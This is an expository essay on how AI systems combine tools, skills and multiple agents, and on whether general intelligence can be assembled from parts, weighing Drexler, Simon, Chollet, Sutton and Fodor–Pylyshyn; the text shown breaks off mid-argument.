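A model that chooses its own tools can go wrong in many ways. It may answer from memory when it should have looked something up, or call a tool it doesn't need. It may confuse two tools with similar descriptions, or choose the right tool and give it a customer number instead of an order number. It may also misread a correct result. A badly formed request is much easier to fix than some other mistakes because it usually produces an error message, which the model can read before trying again. But a well-formed request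 to the wrong tool returns a plausible result with no warning, and later calls may then build on it (a later section covers how fast such errors add up).

### Many tools, packaged skills and code

Connecting tools to models used to require a lot of repeated work. If 10 applications each need access to 50 services, and every pair needs its own connector, engineers have to write 500 connectors. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, gives applications and services a common format. Each service has a server that lists its tools, with their descriptions and argument formats, and accepts calls in a standard form. Each application needs only one client to call these servers, so 10 clients and 50 servers replace the 500 connectors.

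This makes it easy to attach hundreds of tools to one model, but their descriptions then become a problem. If 200 tools have descriptions of 300 tokens each, the model has to read 60,000 tokens before it gets to the question, and many of the descriptions will be similar. With tool search, the model starts with a single tool for searching the catalog, enters what it needs, and receives only the descriptions that match.

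Anthropic reported in November 2025 that tool search had raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49 to 74 percent on internal tests with large tool collections, and that of the newer Opus 4.5 from 79.5 to 88.1 percent. The gains suggest that a long list of tools lowers accuracy even when the right tool is on it, and that the effect is smaller for stronger models. However, these are a company's figures for its own product, and they compare two ways of presenting a large collection. They don't show how accuracy changes as tools are gradually added.

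Comparisons across benchmarks can make extra tools look helpful when the tasks also differ. Kim and colleagues tested agents on six benchmarks with between 2 and 16 tools and found higher success where there were more tools. But they also rated the benchmark with 16 tools, a set of routine office tasks called Workbench, as the simplest in structure. To isolate the effect of extra tools, researchers would have to keep the tasks fixed and add irrelevant tools.

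Tool search also shares a weakness with routing, since it has to estimate a tool's usefulness from a description. If the search misses the right tool, the model may never have the option to use it.

Instructions can also be loaded only when needed, in the form of packaged skills. Anthropic introduced its version in October 2025. A skill is a folder of written guidance for a type of task, such as filling in a company's expense forms, often with scripts and example files. The model at first sees only the skill's name and a short description, and it reads the rest when a task requires it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent systems by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), calls this progressive disclosure. A skill often contains instructions for combining other components in a way that somebody has already worked out. Unlike a calculator, it may compute nothing itself.

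Code is the most flexible way to combine tools. Suppose the shop's manager wants to know how many of last month's 500 late orders went through each carrier. With separate tool calls, the model would have to request 500 records, read them all, and keep count. With code, it can write a short program to look up each order and count the carriers. The harness runs the program and the model reads only the totals, which saves tokens and avoids the risk of miscopying a number from any of the 500 records.

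A program can also branch on a condition, repeat a step until a test succeeds, or store a result for later. If no existing tool does what the task requires, the model can often write one. In principle, the system is then no longer limited to a fixed set of operations, since a general programming language can express any procedure a computer can carry out. But the harness still limits what the program can reach, so code can't look up an order if nothing connects it to the shop's records. The model also has to come up with the right procedure, which it may fail to do.

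### Several agents under an orchestrator

A model can use another model as a tool. In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator typically divides a task, hands the parts to other agents, and assembles what they return. Each agent runs its own loop of tool calls. Because each agent also has its own history, a team can process more material than would fit in a single history, and its members can work at the same time. But each agent has access to the others' work only through their messages.

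Kim and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison of such designs so far, with 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every system the same tools and task prompts. A single agent served as the baseline for four kinds of team:

- independent agents, which work separately and whose outputs the system then simply joins together
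- centralized teams, with an orchestrator that assigns work and checks the results
- decentralized teams, whose members debate with one another until they reach a consensus
- hybrid teams, which have an orchestrator and also let members exchange messages directly

The results varied enormously between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | One agent's success rate | Best team (relative change) | Worst team (relative change) |
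|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

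Averaged over everything, teams did 0.3 percent worse than a single agent.

The records of the agents' work explain the two extremes fairly well. In the financial tasks, one agent could study news and regulation, another a company's official filings, and a third the effects on its operations, all without waiting for each other. An orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and covered them less thoroughly.

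The Minecraft tasks involved making objects from a recipe. To make a wall, a single agent had to look up the recipe, move the materials into place, and craft the wall. The centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. Each step depended on the one before, so the agents could gain nothing by working in parallel, and their messages used up part of a limited budget.

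Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. The rule predicted the result correctly for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. It fits less well elsewhere. On office tasks, for example, decentralized teams improved on a single-agent baseline of 63 percent. The rule corresponds to a statistical interaction between the baseline and the number of agents, which does not hold up after a correction for having only six benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues treat it as a pattern rather than a confirmed effect. The effect that holds up best under the same correction is that tasks easy for one agent are easy in general.

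The study also reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralized teams. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' records. The difference is far smaller when measured by failed tasks. Independent teams failed on 63 percent of tasks on average, about 1.2 times the single-agent rate of 53 percent. Checking seems to help, since centralized teams failed about as often as single agents.

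That help required many more turns of reasoning. A single agent took 7.2 on average, a centralized team 27.7, and a hybrid team 44.3. The study states that it matched the systems' budgets for reasoning tokens, but it also reports that centralized teams achieved about a third as much success per token as single agents, at nearly the same success rate. Both can be true only if the matched budget left out many of the tokens the teams used. A team that only ties with a single agent under these conditions is therefore less efficient, which the success rates alone don't show.

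The number of turns a team takes grows faster than the number of agents. A curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to their data predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. In a test with up to nine agents, the weaker of two Google models did best with seven, while the stronger one did best with fewer when its agents debated as equals. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds a comparable turning point in application development, where token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that. Token use per agent is a different measure from success, so the similar numbers may be a coincidence.

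In the web research tasks, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, even though the orchestrator makes the plan. With Anthropic's models, they also did better than teams in which every member was strong, succeeding on 42 percent of tasks compared with 32 percent. This second result did not hold for OpenAI's or Google's models. In a further set of trials, centralized teams that mixed different models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the strong model. These trials provide little evidence that varied components will make up for one another's weaknesses, although they covered only 13 mixtures on a single benchmark.

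People chose the team structure in all these experiments, and the choice often mattered more than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues derived a rule from their measurements that picked the best structure for 87 percent of held-out combinations, but these came from the same six benchmarks. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proposes automating the design work. One agent attempts a task, another diagnoses its failures, and a third rewrites the prompts, tools and control flow before the next attempt. An outer loop would improve this procedure over many tasks, so that it could build a good harness for a new task in fewer attempts. The paper describes the algorithms but gives no experimental results.

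## The view that general intelligence can be assembled from parts

Most of the systems described so far combine parts to save money or to add something a single model lacks. Some theorists go further and claim that general intelligence can come from combining parts that are not generally intelligent themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler gives the fullest version of this claim for AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He calls it Comprehensive AI Services, a growing pool of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part, and together can do whatever people ask for. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler explained that he used "comprehensive" in place of the "general" in "artificial general intelligence" because people take the usual term to mean a single agent.

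The argument has four premises:

1. Complex tasks break down into simpler ones that depend on each other only a little.
2. Specialists can learn the simpler tasks more cheaply than one generalist can learn them all.
3. Engineers can replace a specialist, or add one, without retraining the rest.
4. A competent coordinator can divide any task among the specialists, which makes the whole set general.

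### Why complex tasks might break into parts

The idea that complex things come in loosely connected parts is much older than modern AI. Simon (1962) illustrated it in *The Architecture of Complexity* with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, they have to stop, and whatever they are assembling falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he loses all his work on it. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. This takes 111 assemblies per watch (100 + 10 + 1), but a phone call undoes only the assembly in progress.

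Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a call each time either of them adds a piece. Completing an assembly of n pieces without a call then takes, on average,

(0.99^(−n) − 1) / 0.01

attempts to add a piece. For Tempus, n is 1,000 and the answer is about 2.3 million. For Hora, n is 10, which gives about 10.6 attempts per assembly and 1,170 per watch, so Hora works about 2,000 times as fast. (Simon's own figure was 4,000. Teaching notes from MIT credit the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with pointing out the mistake.)

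A second example, about problem solving, appears in the University of Colorado's notes on *The Architecture of Complexity*. A burglar is trying to open a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. If the burglar can only test complete combinations, opening the safe takes 5 × 10^19 tries on average, half of the 100^10 possible combinations. If the safe is faulty and the burglar can tell when each dial reaches the right setting, it takes an average of 50 tries per dial, or 500 in total. The number of combinations is the same, but the burglar can now find each setting separately. Breaking a task into parts therefore helps a problem solver only if there is some way to tell whether a part is right before the whole is finished.

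Simon called many complex systems "nearly decomposable", meaning that the interactions between their parts are weak but not negligible. For example, the air in a room mixes within minutes, while heat leaks through the walls over hours, so one can predict the room's temperature for a while without knowing much about the room next door.

Some systems fit this pattern badly. *Complex systems (2011)* points out that labor unions and business lobbies influence politics without being parts of the state, and that they also belong to other systems. Intelligence may have similar cross-cutting elements. For example, a chemist and a tax adviser know different things, but both have to work out what a client wants from a vague request. According to the reading notes *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)*, Simon also accepted that important systems without such a structure might exist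 and largely escape our understanding. This weakens the premise considerably, because if people can only analyze systems that break into parts, the pattern will look more common than it is.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the mind itself as a collection of parts in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He wrote that the power of intelligence comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". Communications of the ACM's *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, an article co-written by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, repeats his example of drinking tea, which takes one agent for grasping the cup, another for keeping it level, another for thirst and several for movement. None of them needs to know what drinking tea is. (Whether people really think this way is the subject of a later section.)

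The same article argues that self-driving cars work better when engineers split the job into parts. In 2016 Nvidia trained a single network to turn camera images directly into steering. The network could only keep to a lane and usually needed human help within hours, while Waymo's more modular system could change lanes, follow a route and go thousands of hours without help. But Nvidia's network was a research project and Waymo's system was its main product, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from modularity.

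### Why specialists might be cheaper

Drexler points to how people divide up learning. Organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering depend little on each other, so different people can study them at the same time. With software, developers can also copy a trained system at almost no cost, whereas each new chemist has to start from the beginning. A specialized component can also learn from experience that the final task rarely provides. For example, children chasing balls are rarely seen on roads but are common in playgrounds, so a component that learned about people's behavior in many settings could help a car more than training on driving alone.

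A mathematical result also favors decomposition. Salatiello describes it for functions with a tree structure, such as a function that combines eight inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and then combines the last two. To approximate such a function with error ε, a network with a single hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units, where n is the number of inputs and m measures how smooth the function is. A deep network needs on the order of (n − 1)ε^(−2/m). With n = 8, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the single-layer network needs 100 million units and the deep network needs 700. The deep network needs far fewer units because each of its parts learns a function of only two inputs.

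However, this holds only if the deep network's connections include the function's tree. Experiments with modular networks show a similar condition. Salatiello reports that these networks generalize well to new combinations when researchers know the task's structure and can assign modules accordingly, but that when the structure is unknown, the modules often don't specialize and bring no consistent benefit. Specialized parts are therefore more efficient if someone already knows how to divide the task, which may be the hardest thing to find out about an unfamiliar task.

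Replacing and adding parts is easier to defend. When a single network learns a new task, training may change numbers that its older skills depend on and make those skills worse. This can't happen if each task has its own module and only that module changes. *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) makes a related case from engineering practice. For instance, a model's knowledge is limited to its training data, but a search component can supply documents published this morning.

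Cheap specialist models don't have to stay separate, though. DeepSeek trained a single model, DeepSeek-V4, to replace its specialists, so the company evidently found specialization useful for training but unnecessary in the finished product.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Salatiello's larger thesis is that modularity is a basic principle of both natural and artificial intelligence, and he supports it with a famous result from the 1990s, the No Free Lunch theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready. In its version for learning, it says that if we average over every possible function f that could have produced the data, giving each equal weight, then

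average over f of error(A, f) = average over f of error(B, f)

for any two learning methods A and B, where "error" means error on cases that were not in the training data.

For example, suppose a forecaster sees the weather on Monday and Tuesday and has to predict Wednesday's. Each day is either wet or dry, so there are eight possible sequences. Whatever happened on the first two days, Wednesday is wet in one of the two remaining sequences and dry in the other. A forecaster who always predicts the same weather as Tuesday is right in four of the eight sequences, and so is one who always predicts the opposite.

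Salatiello concludes that researchers should build specialized modules instead of one general architecture, because no set of built-in assumptions suits every problem and good assumptions must be specific to a problem.

The usual reply is that nobody needs to solve every possible problem. The theorem gives each patternless world as much weight as a world like ours, and the patternless worlds vastly outnumber the others. With only 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 different cases and 2^1,048,576 ways to label them. Programs up to half a million bits long could produce fewer than one in 2^500,000 of these labelings, so nearly all of them have no description much shorter than a full list. Real problems do have patterns. Tomorrow's weather tends to resemble today's, objects keep their shape when they move, and causes that operated last year usually still operate. A learner that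 assumes such regularities could do well on a huge range of real problems while doing worse on problems that never occur.

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an exploratory essay, defines compact general intelligence as a single method that works across the domains found in the real world but not necessarily in all conceivable ones. It contrasts this with ensemble general intelligence, which selects or generates many narrow methods and combines them. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't favor either one, because a collection of modules with a router is also a learning method and, like a single large network, does no better than any other when averaged over all possible problems.

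Salatiello could still make the weaker argument that different assumptions may help with different kinds of real problems. Only experiments can settle this, and the success of Transformers on text, images and sound suggests that these kinds of problems share more structure than one might have guessed. Salatiello acknowledges that performance has kept improving with larger models and more data, but replies that this requires a great deal of money and energy and that public training data is running out. These are reasons to expect modular systems to be cheaper, but they don't show that a single broad learner is impossible.

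### Who divides the work

Suppose a manufacturer asks a system of specialists why its new glue fails in winter. The recipe may be at fault, the glue may have frozen in a warehouse, or customers may be using it on damp surfaces. To send useful questions to the right specialists, the system's coordinator has to think of these explanations and know what evidence would distinguish them. A coordinator that could do this for any request would need to know something about nearly everything and understand how those things relate, which sounds a lot like general intelligence. The system's generality would then come from its coordinator, with the specialists supplying depth.

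Drexler thinks managing work and doing it require mostly different knowledge. The manager of a chemical plant coordinates chemists, engineers, accountants and sales staff without needing most of what they know, and organizations like this achieve things that no member could alone. One result from the previous section supports his view. In web research, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. But every employee in a chemical plant is generally intelligent. A chemist who receives a badly framed question can notice the problem and send the question back, which a narrow program might not do. Companies are therefore evidence that general minds can combine into something broader, but not that narrow ones can.

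Drexler also suggests that much of the coordination could be a kind of lookup. If a system represents both tasks and services as vectors, with similar ones close together, it can send each task to the nearest service. He pictures the services as tiles covering a space of tasks, with larger tiles for broader services. An algorithm he cites can find close matches among ten million vectors in milliseconds. This works for choosing a service, but the question about the glue spans several services, so somebody has to divide it before a lookup can help.

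The most important part of Drexler's answer concerns tasks that no existing service can handle. Developing a new service is itself a service, so such a task goes to a system that trains a new component for it. If that fails, the task goes to a slower, broader system that searches for new architectures, training methods and data. Drexler equates general intelligence with this open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. He adds that the system that learns can be separate from the one that does the work. For example, a translation program can stay fixed after release while a different system uses errors from all its users to build the next version.

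A service that could build a competent system for any task could handle tasks that nobody foresaw, which a fixed set of specialists can't do. Such a service would also have the full ability to learn, so Drexler concedes a good deal to the rival view that generality lies in that ability. He still disputes that the ability must belong to one system. He argues that AI research consists of separate jobs, such as designing training algorithms, benchmarks and chips, and that none of them requires universal competence.

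But somebody has to divide up the research too, so the same objection applies to that task. The regress could end with people, and in 2019 Drexler expected that defining what to search for would depend on human insight for some time. It could also end with rules so simple that following them takes no understanding, as in Minsky's society, where the agents that activate other agents are no more intelligent than the rest. Current systems usually use a large language model as the final coordinator, and it tends to be their most general component.

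### What the view predicts

If general intelligence is an ensemble, getting better at one kind of task should not reliably help with unrelated ones, whereas if it is compact, improvements should spread widely, even to new domains. Drexler counts the reuse of a component as a powerful form of transfer, so on his version of the ensemble view, improving a component should help the tasks that share it, such as driving and playground safety in his example, and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers could test this by improving one component of a system and measuring which tasks benefit.

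The view also implies that a system could reach human breadth even if every part stays fixed between updates, as long as new parts are added quickly enough. Someone who thinks generality lies in the learner would expect such a system to get stuck on the first task its parts don't cover, and would attribute the intelligence to the process that supplies new parts. Unlike people who think neural networks lack systematic composition, those who hold this view expect networks to work well as components, since ordinary software can combine the parts.

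Drexler also made a riskier prediction, that stretching one system over the whole range of human knowledge would bring diminishing returns. He found it implausible that training a single system could be the best way to get both witty conversation and skillful driving. Automated driving still relies mostly on dedicated systems. But single language models now converse, translate, write programs and answer chemistry questions, which is much of the breadth he expected from a pool of specialists. On unfamiliar tasks, the best single model usually outperforms a router that chooses among several.

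Drexler could reply that such models divide the work internally, and he cited an early mixture-of-experts translation system as a sign that networks learn to do this without explicit instruction. That reply is less convincing because a typical expert turned out to do a mix of different work.

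## The view that generality must lie in the learner

On the rival view, general intelligence is the ability to build new services, and Drexler's services are only its products. François Chollet defends this as a point about measurement. He wants tests to measure how efficiently a system learns, discounting whatever its builders already knew. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues from the history of engineering. He thinks general learning methods keep outperforming hand-built structure as computing gets cheaper.

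### Whose intelligence a score reflects

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it and could probably have learned many other things. We can't infer the same about a machine. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but neither the program nor the knowledge that went into it was much use beyond similar board games. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that when engineers study a task and write down a solution, the intelligence is theirs, and the resulting program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

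Training a system on data doesn't necessarily change this. Chollet describes a table that stores past situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, the system looks up the most similar entry and repeats its action. With unlimited data, such a table could play any video game well and still be useless for anything else. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it.

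Researchers usually test a system on cases missing from its training data. Chollet calls success on such cases "system-centric generalization". "Developer-aware generalization" is stricter, because the cases must also be new to the people who built the system. In the 1960s, for example, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. A particular puzzle might be new to the program, but Evans had already worked out how to solve puzzles of that type.

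The stricter standard matters a great deal for systems made of parts, because an engineer who knows what kind of task is coming can choose the components, write the routing rules and adjust the prompts to suit it. A high score on new examples of that task then partly reflects the engineer's choices.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency as a formula

Chollet's formula for the intelligence of a system, over a set of tasks he calls its scope, is

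I = average over tasks T of [ ω_T θ_T Σ_C p_C · GD / (P + E) ].

θ_T is the skill level that counts as solving task T, and ω_T is the value we place on reaching it. C is a curriculum, one possible course of practice, and p_C is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system to the required skill level, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time scores lower.

The fraction contains generalization difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E). Chollet measures all three against S, the shortest program that solves the task. H(S) is the length of S in bits, and H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when X is available for free. If M₀ is the system before practice, M_t the system at step t, d_t the data it receives at that step, and R the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice cases, then

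P = [H(S) − H(S | M₀)] / H(S)

E = Σ_t [H(S | M_t) − H(S | M_t, d_t)] / H(S)

GD = H(S | R, M₀) / H(S).

Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it practices. Experience is the relevant new information that practice supplies. If a slow learner fails to absorb a lesson, the same lesson counts as experience again the next time, but repeating it after the system has learned it adds none. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing given both the starting system and the best practice-time program.

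Chollet gives a small example of how a short rule that fits the practice data may lack what a new case requires. Suppose a system has to label points on a line, and during practice it sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero". This rule fails if the test point is −0.1 and its label is "true". A longer program that stores both practice points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, although its extra code looked unnecessary during practice.

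Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game and both win 90 percent of their test matches, and the shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. Program A's engineers knew the game and built in 800 of those bits, so A gets 200 from practice. Program B starts with 200 bits, perhaps some general ideas about turns and counting, and gets 800 from practice.

| | Program A | Program B |
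|---|---|---|
| Test matches won | 90% | 90% |
| Priors (P) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Experience (E) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Chollet would score B four times as high as A. P and E add up to 1 for both programs, so the difference comes entirely from GD. Whatever the engineers built in cannot count as new, so GD can't exceed 1 − P. That limit is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, and the example assumes that half of it remains after the practice-time program is taken into account.

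B's advantage depends on how quickly it learns. If it had to see everything five times before learning it, E would rise to 4.0 and the fraction would fall to 0.4 / 4.2, or about 0.095, slightly below A's. A program with the whole solution built in has a GD of zero, so it scores zero however well it plays. A router in front of ten thousand finished specialists also scores zero on every task they already cover.

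The result also depends on the scope of tasks. Chollet doesn't think people are intelligent over all conceivable tasks. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always moves to the farthest remaining point. He therefore proposes the range of human tasks as the scope for general AI.

This view is compatible with composition. In Chollet's scheme, a learner produces a separate program for each task, and it could do so by combining operations it already has. He also suggests that people may be born assuming that information in the world has a modular and hierarchical structure. But the learner has to find the right combination itself, and any operations its builders supplied count as priors.

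### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes a pattern he sees throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from a simpler method that makes better use of computation. In chess, programs based on human understanding of the game lost to massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, when search was combined with learning through self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge.

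Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as though the available computation were fixed, because it changes little during a typical project. Over longer periods it grows enormously. If its price halved every two years, for example, the same budget would buy 32 times as much after ten years. A method that can use the extra computation keeps improving, and he thinks search and learning are the two that can do so without an obvious limit.

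A hand-written division of labor is a piece of human knowledge about how a task breaks into parts, so Sutton's argument applies to it. If he is right, fixed pipelines and routing rules will help for a while and then lose to systems that learn how to divide the work. His cases support building in less structure, but they don't show that built-in structure is useless or how little of it is enough. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same detector everywhere in an image and so builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

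Sutton and Chollet disagree on this point. Chollet thinks general AI systems should start with what infants seem to start with, including basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. Sutton gives a nearly identical list as examples of what not to build in: space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. He counts Go as a success for general methods, while Chollet pointed out in 2019 that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, had found no use outside board games. A learner can be excellent at using more computation and still need far more practice than a person.

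Results on Chollet's own benchmark later followed something like Sutton's pattern. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test-taker sees about three pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) recounts that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. This almost purely compositional approach remained dominant for three years. In 2024, test-time training, in which a neural network keeps adjusting its weights on each task's few examples, scored 53.5 percent. The 2024 competition also had more teams and over $1 million in prizes, compared with $20,000 in 2020, so some of the improvement may be due to extra effort.

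### From the prompt into the model

Step-by-step reasoning took a similar path. In 2022 researchers found that language models solved more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. At first the technique was entirely outside the model: people wrote the prompts, and the weights stayed the same. OpenAI developed the idea internally and in 2024 released o1, a model trained to reason this way without a special prompt. DeepSeek similarly brought the abilities of separate specialist models into one model by training it to imitate them. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the most general ideas in today's harnesses will also move into models.

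Anyone who believes that generality lies in the learner can take this as a sign that software outside the model is often temporary. Some of it, such as access to recent information, will have to stay outside, but a model can learn when to look things up, how to divide a problem, and how to check an answer.

The episode supports Sutton better than it supports Chollet. People discovered that writing out steps helps, so by a developer-aware count, OpenAI moved a human insight from the prompt into the model's priors. But o1 learned which steps to write through reinforcement, without engineers specifying them, which is how Sutton says progress usually happens.

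### What Sutton and Chollet say now

Many AI researchers cite *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to build larger language models, but Sutton is much less enthusiastic about them. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued that these models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. He said they also have no goal by which to tell a good action from a bad one, and they don't change when something unexpected happens.

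Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem often notices that an approach is failing and switches to another. An agent that gets a surprising result from a tool can do the same. In both cases the adjustment lasts only as long as the text the model is reading, because its weights stay fixed. Much of the dispute is over whether this counts as learning. Patel also asked why a language model couldn't serve as the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that it could in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it. He admitted that he was speculating about why.

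By his May 2026 lecture at MIT, Sutton was calling language models both an example of the bitter lesson and a counterexample, because they use massive computation but depend on human knowledge in their training text. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) also describes his alternative, an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An OaK agent notices features of its world and turns each one into a problem for itself, like a baby trying to get a toy to make the same sound again. Solving the problem gives the agent an option, which is a way of acting that it can use later, and it learns to predict what each option leads to.

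Sutton does not object to components as such, since an OaK agent would end up with a great many. He wants the agent to make them itself, while it is in use, from a core program that he imagines could fit on about five pages. No large working example exists. Sutton told the audience that the main obstacle is continual learning, because networks that keep training tend to forget old skills or lose the ability to learn new ones. In July 2026 he left John Carmack's company Keen to work on the problem at his own lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, in The Decoder, quotes him calling present deep learning methods "weak and inefficient".

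Chollet has kept his definition but changed his assessment of AI systems. In 2019 he compared deep learning models to the lookup table described above. *ARC-AGI-3*, for which he designed the benchmark, grants that models trained to reason have some ability to handle new problems. It still defines artificial general intelligence as the capacity to learn any skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do. It objects that the models reason well only in areas where they already have knowledge, whereas it describes human reasoning as not bound by knowledge of the subject. That contrast is overstated, since people also reason much better about familiar subjects.

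### Notebooks, notation and culture

If outside help doesn't count towards a machine's intelligence, the same rule might exclude much of a person's. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it with paper and a method they learned at school. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers took this further. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook and carries it everywhere. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that if the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and he relies on it just as readily, it is part of his mind. By the same reasoning, a language model's files, search engine and calculator could be part of the system whose intelligence we are measuring.

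Chollet partly accepts this, writing that outside resources and the pooled efforts of many people make human intelligence more general, but only incrementally. He could add that Otto filled his own notebook, whereas engineers usually build a model's harness for it. That distinction is weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone invents the notation they use. Written numerals, for example, were invented by other people and taught to us. A learner still has to master them, and Chollet's formula would count that work as experience. A model that works out how to use an unfamiliar tool from its description has done some of that work, but one that follows an engineer's ready-made sequence of calls has done very little.

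Culture poses a similar problem for Sutton. Patel raised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that seal hunting in the Arctic takes so many steps that no individual could work them all out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders and perhaps improve a detail. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals, and said that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He may be right about how learning works, but copying and accumulated knowledge are probably a large part of why human abilities range so widely and include things squirrels can't do, such as building semiconductors.

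### Measuring what a trained model already knows

Chollet's ranking of the two card players was easy because the example supplied their priors. Researchers have no agreed way to find the priors of a real language model. The formula requires the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can compute such lengths. Researchers could look for approximations, but they would still have to work out how much of a solution is already present in billions of weights. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical.

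He gets around this by comparing only systems with similar priors and using tasks that need nothing beyond what infants already have. He adds that a test built this way shouldn't be used on systems with more extensive priors. Read strictly, that rule excludes every large language model, the systems people now most want to test, because they are trained on vast amounts of human text.

Private test tasks help only if the model hasn't seen many similar ones. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the benchmark, the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC or colors. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors ARC uses for those numbers. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, but could not tell how much of the score this explained or whether Google had trained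 on such tasks deliberately. The foundation's newest benchmark uses private tasks designed to be unlike the public ones and compares how many actions people and machines need to solve them. This measures efficiency from the first encounter onward, but doesn't account for what the model learned beforehand.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet never claimed that his efficiency-based definition was the one true definition. He offered it as a guide for research, and it can still guide research on systems whose starting points are known to be similar, such as two copies of one model with different harnesses.

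## The view that neural networks lack systematic composition

Chollet and Sutton disagree about how much to build into a learner. An older position is that a general mind needs, above all, thoughts made of parts that it can rearrange. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack such thoughts. They were criticizing connectionism, a 1980s research program that modeled the mind as a network of simple units.

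### The systematicity argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. A symbol system guarantees this, because it makes both thoughts from the same parts by the same rule.
3. A network does not guarantee it, unless the network merely implements a symbol system.
4. So the mind is a symbol system at the level of thought, even if it runs on a network of neurons.

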